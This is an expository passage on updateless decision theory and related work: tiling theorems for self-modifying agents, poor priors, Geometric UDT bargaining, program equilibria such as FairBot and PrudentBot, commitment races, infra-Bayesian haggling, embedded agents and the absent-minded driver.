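### A policy its own prior never regrets

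The first argument for not updating is that UDT1.1, by definition, chooses the best policy according to its prior, so no later change of policy can have higher expected utility under that prior. An updating agent has no such guarantee. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, for example, it would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to hand over the $100.

An agent that can rewrite itself might use this freedom to get rid of its own decision theory. In August 2024, Abram Demski knew of no theorem that ruled this out for UDT. The following March, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, offered several, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time, as a tile repeats across a floor. Three of the results are:

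| Version | What the theorem assumes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1.1 | Payoffs depend only on outward behavior | The agent settles everything in one calculation, so it has no later choices to trust |
| UDT1 | The same, and if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its actions | This comes close to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions |
| UDT1 | Each self-modification changes one response, and the agent knows its own decision rule and trusts it to choose well | The agent must know how good a choice will be before knowing what it is |

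In each case, the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. The first proof is that for any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behavior without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. If payoffs depend only on behavior, the two policies are worth the same. Some assumption like this is necessary, because a world could otherwise punish agents for keeping their decision theory.

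UDT1 needs more because it can settle for a poor combination of outputs, as with the two numbered copies. It might then prefer to become UDT1.1. The second theorem assumes that such cases don't arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

The third theorem is the most interesting, because the agent can trust its later choices without predicting them, knowing only that they will follow the UDT1 rule. The proof gives the same value to a self-modification that forces a later action and to leaving the rule alone and learning that it will produce that action. The forced action can't beat the best available one, and the agent expects its own rule to do at least that well, so it gains nothing by forcing an action. But this is a strong assumption, like assuming you know how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

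All of this trust is relative to the prior. The theorems give an agent with foolish initial beliefs no reason to reconsider them.

### When the prior is poor

Demski and colleagues think this matters most for an agent that still has mathematics to work out. They would like to build UDT on logical induction, whose early prices can be almost anything. An agent that kept using those prices would base its decisions about digits of pi on essentially arbitrary numbers.

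They hope that UDT could act as though it had updated wherever this does no harm. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice flips before the one that counts. If that flip lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay $100.

In Version A, Omega pays if the agent would have handed over $10 after seeing these same practice flips. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads, given those flips, is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice flips, the probability is 11/12 and a policy of paying loses about 83 cents on average, so a UDT agent refuses.

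In Version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of handing over the money, averaged over all the sequences of practice flips the agent might have seen. Let e be the probability of a particular sequence. Agreeing to pay after that sequence adds ½ × e × $100 = $50e to the agent's expected winnings, because the final flip lands tails half the time overall, and it costs at most $10e. UDT therefore pays no matter which flips it has seen, even after a thousand heads in a row.

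So UDT uses the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning does. A good logical prior might treat a calculation like a series of practice flips. An agent that learns by thinking would then have to treat its whole new set of beliefs as an observation, and an ordinary logical inductor can't assign probabilities in advance to anything so large. Eisenstat devised a modified inductor that can. But the agent must also judge what would follow from each possible response to such an observation, and there are only conjectures so far about what extra conditions would make this possible. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say it isn't a very good one.

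### The price of deciding in advance

An updateless agent can still use the facts it learns, as it does when predicting draws from the urn, but it has to decide in advance how its actions will depend on those facts.

Suppose a quiz host might ask whether some distant digit of pi is even, and Omega might use the same digit for a mugging. An agent that foresees exactly these two situations can calculate the digit for the host and still pay Omega. A real agent has no such list. If it uses the digit wherever that seems helpful, it gives up what it could have gained from parties who predict it. If it commits itself to ignoring the digit, it will sometimes ignore it in situations it never imagined, where the digit would have been useful. Nor can it learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. (Commitment races between agents,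 a subject of the next section, come from the same trade-off.)

Demski's post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how costly it can become to keep acting on an old prior. Omega runs an ordinary counterfactual mugging, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega returns with the same offer, based on the same coin flip, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week instead. The prior still gives the two results equal weight, so UDT pays every time. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 to benefit a world it has known for nearly two years isn't real. Demski expects readers to feel even less comfortable if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

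His other example challenges the claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging. Imagine a prior that gives some weight to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act like an updating agent. A UDT agent on Earth has to consider that reward when deciding whether to pay. Paying is worth $4,950 on average on Earth. If Lizard World has a weight of 1%, a reward of more than 0.99 × $4,950 / 0.01 = $490,050 makes the agent refuse, no matter how much evidence it has that it is on Earth. If the lizards instead rewarded not updating, they could make the agent refuse to update even where updating would be harmless.

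An agent that has to learn what sort of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which will include many such lizards. This problem usually doesn't arise in puzzles about UDT, because the agent's prior contains only the puzzle.

A defender of UDT can reply that it sacrifices something in one world only when its prior supplies a good reason. Demski answers that the reason is good only if the prior is. He imagines people who have narrowed down their prior to two candidates and are building an AI that could find out which is right. They would want it to find out and act on the answer, not remain undecided between the two forever. People who are unsure which prior they endorse have the same reason to let their own prior change.

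### Acting on old news

Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. For example, an agent could start acting on each fact a year after learning it. In the repeated mugging, this agent would pay for 52 weeks and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin before each visit, the agent would keep paying, because it would not yet be acting on the latest result when Omega asked. It would also eventually ignore Lizard World.

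Such an agent isn't stable, because at the start it would want to commit itself to keep paying after the year is up. The length of the delay is also arbitrary. Demski uses the rule mainly to show how badly UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

One commenter preferred an agent that sticks to its prior about physics but learns from experience about logic. Such an agent would pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit of pi, so nobody would have to choose a stage of mathematical ignorance for it to decide from. But an AI that had to write its successor before it could calculate the digit would still want a successor that pays. The commenter's agent would also keep paying forever for the single coin toss.

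### Possibilities the agent never thought of

A prior can be poor because it leaves out a possibility the agent hasn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes learning a fact from becoming aware of a possibility. When a new possibility occurs to it, a "closed-minded" updateless agent sticks to its plan, while an "open-minded" one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of that possibility, then follows the policy that prior recommends.

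They illustrate the difference with Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and both crash if both dare. A predictor moves first, after forecasting how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to dare regardless of its move, so she plans to dare regardless. Only after the predictor dares does Alice consider that some predictors may be crazy and dare whatever she does.

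Let c be the probability Alice thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. A policy of daring is worth −10c and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she settles on 50%, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she settles on 5%, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. She has revised her prior but still hasn't conditioned on what she saw. An updating agent would swerve, because only a crazy predictor would have dared against her plan to dare.

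Open-mindedness can be exploited. A normal predictor that knows Alice will settle on one half can dare to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will then swerve. A closed-minded Alice is safe from this trick but crashes into every crazy predictor she meets. Macé and colleagues define a third kind of agent that keeps its old plan whenever revising it would leave it open to exploitation. They still prefer the open-minded agent, even though it can sometimes be tricked, because its policy is best by the prior it now accepts.

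They don't say how Alice should choose c. Becoming aware of new possibilities also wouldn't help an agent that has already thought of the lizards and given them too much weight. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, uses the term more broadly, for theories that change some probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

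Demski's 2024 post also sketches a way to limit how much an agent gives up in one possible world for the sake of another, by treating the decision as a bargain between them. Suppose Omega will make five visits based on one coin flip, and the agent has $500. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two possible worlds, rather than the average. If it never pays, the product is 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000, and paying three times gives 200 × 30,500 = 6,100,000. The agent therefore pays twice, whereas UDT would pay all five times.

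*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, turns this into a full proposal. It begins with the policy π₀ that an updating agent would follow. Each hypothesis in the prior has an expected utility under π₀, and its gain from any other policy π is the improvement on that figure. The agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains:

(EU₁(π) − EU₁(π₀)) × (EU₂(π) − EU₂(π₀)) × …

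EU₁ is the expected utility if the first hypothesis is correct, EU₂ if the second is, and so on. The mathematician John Nash proposed this product as a solution to bargaining problems, with π₀ as what the parties get if they don't agree.

Demski's example is an AI that has to learn what people value. Its designers think people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will be able to tell which within seconds. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Expected utilities by the original prior are:

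| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whatever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, UDT does what an updating agent would do. The right-hand column represents what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", values that extend to what would have happened in the other world. A detailed simulation of one world inside the other would be enough to make such values matter. With these values, UDT makes rainbows everywhere, even if people turn out to value puppies and it has overwhelming evidence that they do.

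Geometric UDT gives people what they value. Under π₀, the rainbow hypothesis has 100 and the puppy hypothesis has 90. With these numbers, one can gain only if the other loses.

A small change makes a trade possible. Suppose a universe full of rainbows is worth 200 if the AI makes them in the puppy world, where they are cheaper, and all the other numbers stay the same. Let x be the share of the rainbow world that the AI devotes to puppies, and y the share of the puppy world that it devotes to rainbows. The gains over the updating policy are:

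Rainbow hypothesis: 200y − 100x

Puppy hypothesis: 90x − 90y

Their product is largest at x = 1 and y = ¾. The AI fills the rainbow world with puppies and three quarters of the puppy world with rainbows. The results are:

| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| UDT (always rainbows) | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Geometric UDT | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 |

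Under both hypotheses, the policy does better than an updating agent would, by 50 and 22.5. An updateless agent could still choose this policy with a different prior: if it gave the rainbow hypothesis a probability of about 31%, it would rate the policy as highly as any other. Demski calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior of one half. An agent with the honest prior would regret the bargain, since it would have preferred a policy that averages 150.

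A commenter thought always making rainbows was right in Demski's original example. If each hypothesis gives both worlds equal weight, the AI has no reason to find out which world it is in and should make whatever is easier to make. Demski agreed, provided people really want an even split between rainbows and puppies. If the split only expresses their uncertainty about what they want, he argued, Geometric UDT is better by their true values. That is true compared with an updating agent, as long as some trade is better under both hypotheses, but not compared with UDT, which gives people who value rainbows 300 while Geometric UDT gives them 150.

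Hypotheses with opposed utilities cause a more serious problem. Suppose the prior also includes one hypothesis on which people love fountains and another on which they hate them exactly as much, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. A bargain over rainbows and puppies that leaves fountains alone gives both hypotheses a gain of zero, so the product is 50 × 22.5 × 0 × 0 = 0. The updating policy also scores zero, so Geometric UDT no longer prefers the bargain. Demski acknowledges this in the post and confirms in the comments that a single opposed pair is enough. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning, no policy benefits one hypothesis without harming another. He suggests bargaining only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses chosen so that it very probably includes human values, but he doesn't say how to choose it.

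Another commenter noticed that the product of two losses is positive, so the formula could select a policy that does worse than π₀ under every hypothesis. This is easily fixed by excluding policies that do worse than π₀ under even one hypothesis. But with this restriction, the agent's choice about the digit of pi depends on how its designer divides the prior into hypotheses. If "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the first and gains nothing, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis gives each a probability of one half, paying gains an average of $4,950 under that hypothesis, so the agent pays.

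## What happens when several algorithms reason about one another?

In Geometric UDT, the parties to the bargain are hypotheses inside a single agent, which carries out the deal. Separate agents have to find a deal and rely on each other to keep it. This is easier when they all want the same thing. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that if all players have the same utility function, all of them using UDT is a Nash equilibrium with the highest expected utility available. An agent can then use UDT without assuming that the others do. This result applies to Dai's two numbered copies but not to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who value the same outcome differently.

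Suppose each player in the dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets 0.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player submit a computer program instead of an action. Each program can read the others as text before it chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this one:

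```
if my code is identical to the other player's code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Two copies of this program get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a combination a program equilibrium. It doesn't require any logical dependence between the players. Even a CDT player will submit this program if it expects the other player to, because submitting a different one would cause the other program to defect.

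Comparing program texts can support many other outcomes too. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 even if the other player also defects. Tennenholtz proves that any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point occurs in some program equilibrium. The programs carry out the agreed strategies if their texts match, and if one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its threat point.

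Some of these deals are lopsided. Suppose the matching programs make the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate only 40% of the time. The first player gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and the second gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The first player still has no reason to submit anything else, since it would then get at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so although readable code lets players enforce a deal, it doesn't determine which deal they make.

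Matching texts is also a brittle test. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot and credit earlier versions to Howard and McAfee. A CliqueBot defects against a program that does the same thing but has one extra space in its code. It could carry a list of acceptable programs, but somebody else would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

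A more flexible program might simulate its opponent and copy what it does. But if two such programs met, each would simulate the other endlessly. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the opponent's play against it and copying the result. When two of these programs meet, some simulation eventually cooperates outright, and every level above it copies that choice. If ε is 1%, this takes about 100 levels on average.

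### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each waits for a proof about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In fact they cooperate, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The two programs may be written differently, as long as both follow the rule. As in the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem turns "if PA proves it, it's true" into a proof:

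1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves that □B → A and □A → B, where □ again means "PA proves".
2. Suppose that PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A, and it also proves B.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

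The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose a program defects if it can prove its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default and so sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof uses Löb's theorem and is the same as the argument for FairBot, with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument. A real program must stop searching at some proof length, but two FairBots with such limits still cooperate if the limits are high enough.

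### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 3 this way but could have got 5, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious defect. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- in PA, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- in PA+1, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects

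CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot needs PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, to verify that FairBot passes. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't show that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system would prove everything. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

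| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Gets 5 | Both get 1 | Both get 1 | Both get 1 |
| FairBot | Both get 3 | Both get 1 | Both get 3 | Both get 3 |
| PrudentBot | Gets 5 | Both get 1 | Both get 3 | Both get 3 |

Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this general kind can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it tests its opponent against some third program.

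PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, and there are obstacles to several natural definitions of "best". It's easy to construct opponents against which FairBot does better. For example, against a program that cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1. Such opponents resemble the "evil" problems that prevent modal UDT from being optimal everywhere.

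FairBot and PrudentBot also have no utility functions. They are fixed rules for one game, and someone who knows the payoffs has to choose to submit these programs. An agent that maximizes its own expected utility must work out for itself when to behave like FairBot, often without seeing anyone's code.

### Two linked agents and one CDT agent

In 2009, Wei Dai described a case where this goes badly for agents that follow TDT. Omega picks two of three agents at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two of the three follow TDT, so their choices are logically linked, although they want different things. The third follows CDT. All three agents know this, but none knows which of the others it is facing.

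A linked agent has an even chance of facing the other linked agent, which will choose as it does, or the CDT agent, which will defect:

Cooperate: ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

Defect: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

The linked agents cooperate and average 1.5. The CDT agent always faces one of them and gets 5. (Dai's own payoffs, 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for defecting alone, give averages of 2.5 and 6.)

In Dai's story, Omega has built the linked agents and asks you to design the third, which it will show them before the game. If you submit another linked agent, everybody cooperates and yours gets 3. A CDT agent would get 5, so you should submit one, whichever theory you follow. If you had to play in person and could rewrite yourself first, you would turn yourself into something that defects. Dai offered this as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that TDT agents have no reason to change themselves when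 payoffs depend only on the decisions they make.

Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside that class, because the other agents respond not only to what you decide but also to how your decision depends on theirs. He also wondered whether the linked agents might defect whenever you submit a CDT agent. They would each lose half a point, but your agent would get 1 instead of 5, so you would do better to submit a linked agent and get 3. He thought it was an open question who moves first in such a negotiation.

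Threatening to defect works only on designers who respond to incentives. A commenter imagined a child born into a large population of TDT agents with a mutation that makes him follow CDT. He looks like everyone else and does better than they do. Suppose a share s of the population is linked and the rest follow CDT. A linked agent gets 3s by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates when s is above one third. A CDT agent then gets 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s, which is more than 3s. If agents with higher payoffs have more children, the share of linked agents falls until cooperating no longer pays, and then everyone defects and gets 1.

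Several people have replied that Bob gains from being mistaken for a linked agent, not from having a better decision theory. Being able to cheat while others think you can't is an advantage under any theory. One of them compared Bob to a UDT agent in a red room when 99% of UDT agents are in blue rooms. The few in red rooms could defect together, while those in blue rooms would still find it worthwhile to cooperate. On this view, the advantage comes from belonging to a small group whose choices aren't linked to the majority's.

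Dai objected that the situation isn't symmetrical. If two agents follow CDT and one follows TDT, all three defect and the TDT agent gains nothing from being in the minority. The comparison with rooms also has a weakness, because an agent that learns its room's color only later should be updateless about it, and may cooperate whatever the color.

The case weakens an argument for UDT that many people found persuasive, that agents who follow other theories would want to adopt it. A CDT agent among linked agents would lose 2 points by becoming one of them. But the case doesn't show that the linked agents choose badly, since each of them would get 1 instead of 1.5 if they all defected.

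Letting players read one another's code doesn't prevent free riding in games with more than two players. In one three-player game, a cooperator gives 3 points to each of the other players, and a defector gets 2 points for itself. Two linked agents who can see that the third player always defects will still cooperate, because each gets 3 from the other instead of 2 from defecting. The defector gets 8. In a large population that reproduces according to these payoffs, defectors increase until they make up half of it, when both types average 3.5. A population of only linked agents would average 6. CliqueBots, which cooperate only when both other players are CliqueBots, eventually crowd out both types because their cooperation never benefits outsiders.

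### Commitment races

The linked agents at least want each other to cooperate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes such collective action problems from bargaining problems, where several outcomes are efficient and each agent may insist on a different one. Solving one kind of problem doesn't necessarily solve the other.

Chicken is a simple bargaining problem in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both dare they crash and lose 10 each. If Alice examines Bob's code and finds that he will dare no matter what, she does best to swerve. If Bob instead found that Alice would dare no matter what, he would do best to swerve. So each wants to commit to daring before learning what the other has committed to, which creates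 a commitment race. The winner is the player whose commitment the other takes as given when deciding, even if that commitment is made later. For example, if Alice predicts today that Bob will commit to daring tomorrow, and decides to swerve because of it, she loses.

In a race like this, greater intelligence can be a handicap. In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested that if Alice can simulate Bob but he can't simulate her, Bob in effect moves first, because he can treat her decision as a response to his own. Moving second is an advantage in rock-paper-scissors, where the player who can predict the other wins. In Chicken, Alice would have been better off not simulating Bob, but an agent that commits before thinking about its opponent has the least information when it decides.

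Updateless agents seem well placed to avoid this, since they don't have to adapt to what they discover. Alice can examine Bob's code and still follow the policy she would have chosen beforehand. Yudkowsky emphasizes that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant. It can accept offers that benefit both sides while refusing to give in to threats, which leaves others with no reason to threaten it.

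The difficulty is that Alice's policy depends on her prior. Let q be the probability she gives to Bob yielding to anyone who is committed to daring. Otherwise, he is committed to daring himself. If Alice is ready to yield too, suppose that she and a yielding Bob both swerve. Her policies are then worth:

Always dare: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10

Be ready to yield: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

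Daring is better for Alice if q is above 0.9. At q = 0.95, daring is worth 0.45 and being ready to yield is worth −0.05. But if Bob thinks the same about Alice, both of them dare and each loses 10. Each followed the best policy by its own prior, so updatelessness gave neither of them a reason to swerve. They crash because each treats the other's policy as independent of its own. Two agents who knew they were copies would avoid the crash because each would realize that if it committed, the other would too.

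Refusing threats doesn't fully solve this, because the agents may disagree about what counts as a threat. If Bob insists on 60% of a prize because he thinks that is fair, Alice may see this as extortion. They may end up fighting even if both would prefer almost any agreement to a fight. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* similarly argues that agents with extreme enough priors or preferences may consider conflict worth the risk, even though it can end up being costly for everyone.

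Very intelligent agents may not find a way around this, though some people expect them to. Greater intelligence is most likely to help with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed as the agent improves, such as beating a human at Go. Outwitting a rival that improves at the same rate is more like beating a copy of yourself at Go. Greater intelligence gives both sides better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves.

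An agent that updates on mathematics but not on coin tosses never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it stays out of the race to commit first. Its supporters can accept what it loses in counterfactual muggings based on digits of pi if these are rare. A more worrying problem is that it yields to anyone who commits first. Whether that matters depends on how many others are willing to race, which the agent can't control by staying out itself.

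### Infra-Bayesian haggling

In these examples, the agents choose once, based on whatever priors they have. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has sketched a theory of agents that learn to agree, which she calls infra-Bayesian haggling. In infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, and an agent judges a policy by the worst case that the hypothesis allows. A haggling agent starts with the most favorable hypotheses and moves on to less favorable ones when they fail. In a game, it begins by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand. Once a group of agents can guarantee its members' demands, those members fix their strategies, and the other agents continue haggling.

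A simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. Both players start by demanding 5, which they can't both have. If they lower their demands at the same rate, they reach 3 together and cooperate. If Bob lowers his demand half as fast as Alice, their demands become compatible when hers is about 2.14 and his is about 3.57. She then cooperates in every round, while he defects in about 29% of them. If he lowers it less than one sixth as fast, Alice's demand falls to 1 before they can agree. She can get that much by defecting, so she stops there, and they both end up with 1.

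Kosoy claims that every haggling agent ends up with at least the amount it can guarantee for itself. Two agents that lower their demands at about the same pace reach an outcome where neither can do better without making the other worse off. Two very similar agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and they take turns in a version of Chicken where tossing a coin beats both swerving. With three or more agents, the result can be inefficient even if the agents are identical, because different groups may form.

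She originally said that haggling agents in Dai's three-player case would reach an efficient outcome, perhaps with all three cooperating or with one of them defecting. While answering Dai's questions, she realized that this was partly wrong. Three identical agents do all cooperate, but if their paces differ enough, they may all defect. The theory was unpublished at the time, and she hadn't yet found which conditions a learning algorithm must satisfy to haggle this way.

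Kosoy argues that haggling could remove Dai's puzzle. A CDT agent choosing its own learning algorithm would prefer haggling to CDT in a two-player dilemma. In Dai's case, it could become a haggler that is slow to lower its demands, keep defecting while the other two players cooperate, and do no worse than before. But how quickly to concede then becomes a strategic choice, and agents making that choice are playing something like Chicken.

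She doesn't think any theory could avoid this. Suppose some ideal theory gave a definite outcome in every game. By symmetry, two agents following it in Chicken would have to share the advantage equally, for example by tossing a coin. A rock with "dare" written on it would do better, because any sensible opponent swerves. She concludes that different priors do well in different situations and that none is best. Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so it doesn't raise the question of whether agents should want to adopt one. He also didn't want to give much weight to such an early theory, and would find an arbitrary choice of prior unsatisfying.

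### Agents that predict themselves

Another open problem Dai has listed is how humans can reason about logical links when they can't read their own source code. The same problem arises for programs that are similar but not identical. An FDT agent supposes that its own decision function has a different output, and it isn't clear what this implies about a twin whose code differs slightly. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that causal versions of the approach, such as FDT, fail to cooperate in realistic cases of this kind, and that an evidential version does better. An evidential agent needs only a correlation between the two choices, which it might learn from experience.

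*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that learn how their own actions correlate with those of other agents. These "embedded Bayesian agents" consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Standard reinforcement learning instead treats an agent's policy as separate from the environment it is learning about. An embedded Bayesian agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

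Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its partner. Either the partner always acts as the agent does, or it chooses between the two actions with equal probability, independently of the agent. After three rounds in which they act alike, the likelihoods are 1 and 1/8, so the agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 8/9 and expects a match in the next round with a probability of 17/18, or about 94%. Considering that round alone, cooperating is worth about 2.83 and defecting about 1.22. Cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

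The main results depend on a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent gives positive prior probability to the universe it is actually in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents who meet this condition and play together converge, at least approximately, to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own. They also define an embedded equilibrium, which accounts for the agents' actual similarities. Two identical agents with accurate beliefs about their similarity can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though standard game theory recommends defection.

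The convergence result covers only the subjective kind. Experience corrects an agent's predictions about the actions it takes, but not necessarily about the actions it avoids. If two similar agents each start out convinced that the other would defect if they cooperated, both might defect forever, much as an agent may keep taking $5 because it wrongly expects to get nothing from choosing the $10.

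A grain of truth is also hard to guarantee when each agent's behavior depends on its predictions of the others. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and favors simpler ones. AIXI isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. Their universal agents use the oracle to consider universes that contain agents like themselves, and can then predict each other consistently.

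These agents have a reason to expect some similarity from the start. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the same program. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore favors universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's beliefs always contain some link between its own policy and its environment. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With these payoffs, the agent would have to expect its partner to match its choice at least 71% of the time.

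## How should an algorithm act when it has many copies?

Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent with copies may not know which one it is. This seems to leave a gap in its beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the gap with a case that Aaronson calls God's Coin Toss in *PHYS771 Lecture 17*. God flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates two people in separate rooms, one with red hair and one with green hair. If it lands tails, he creates only the person with red hair.

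Suppose you are one of these people, sitting in the dark. You turn on the light and see that your hair is red. Green hair would have proved heads, so red hair should be some evidence for tails. How much depends on what you believed in the dark. If you thought heads had a probability of ½, and that after heads you were equally likely to be either person, the probability of heads is now:

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

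But you could also have counted three people you might be, all equally likely, two of whom exist after heads. Heads then had a probability of 2/3 in the dark, and learning that you have red hair lowers it to 1/2. Both calculations need a probability of being each person, which you can't get from a complete description of the coin and the rooms. Uncertainty about which person you are is called self-locating uncertainty, or "indexical uncertainty" in Dai's terminology.

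Under UDT, the agent chooses the output that is best for all of its copies, without having to work out which copy it is. Everyone in the dark gives the algorithm S the same input, so S returns the same output in every room. To evaluate an output, the agent weights the value of its consequences under each result of the coin toss by the original probability of ½, then adds them up.

### The absent-minded driver

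A driver passes two exits that look identical, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by continuing with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random number each time:

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

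This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an exit and asks which one it is. Under his plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he gives the first a probability of 3/5. If he continues with probability q from here on, he expects 4q − 3q² if this is the first exit and 4 − 3q if it is the second:

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

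The best value is now q = 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1. If he repeated the calculation with each new plan until the answer stopped changing, he would end up at q = 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

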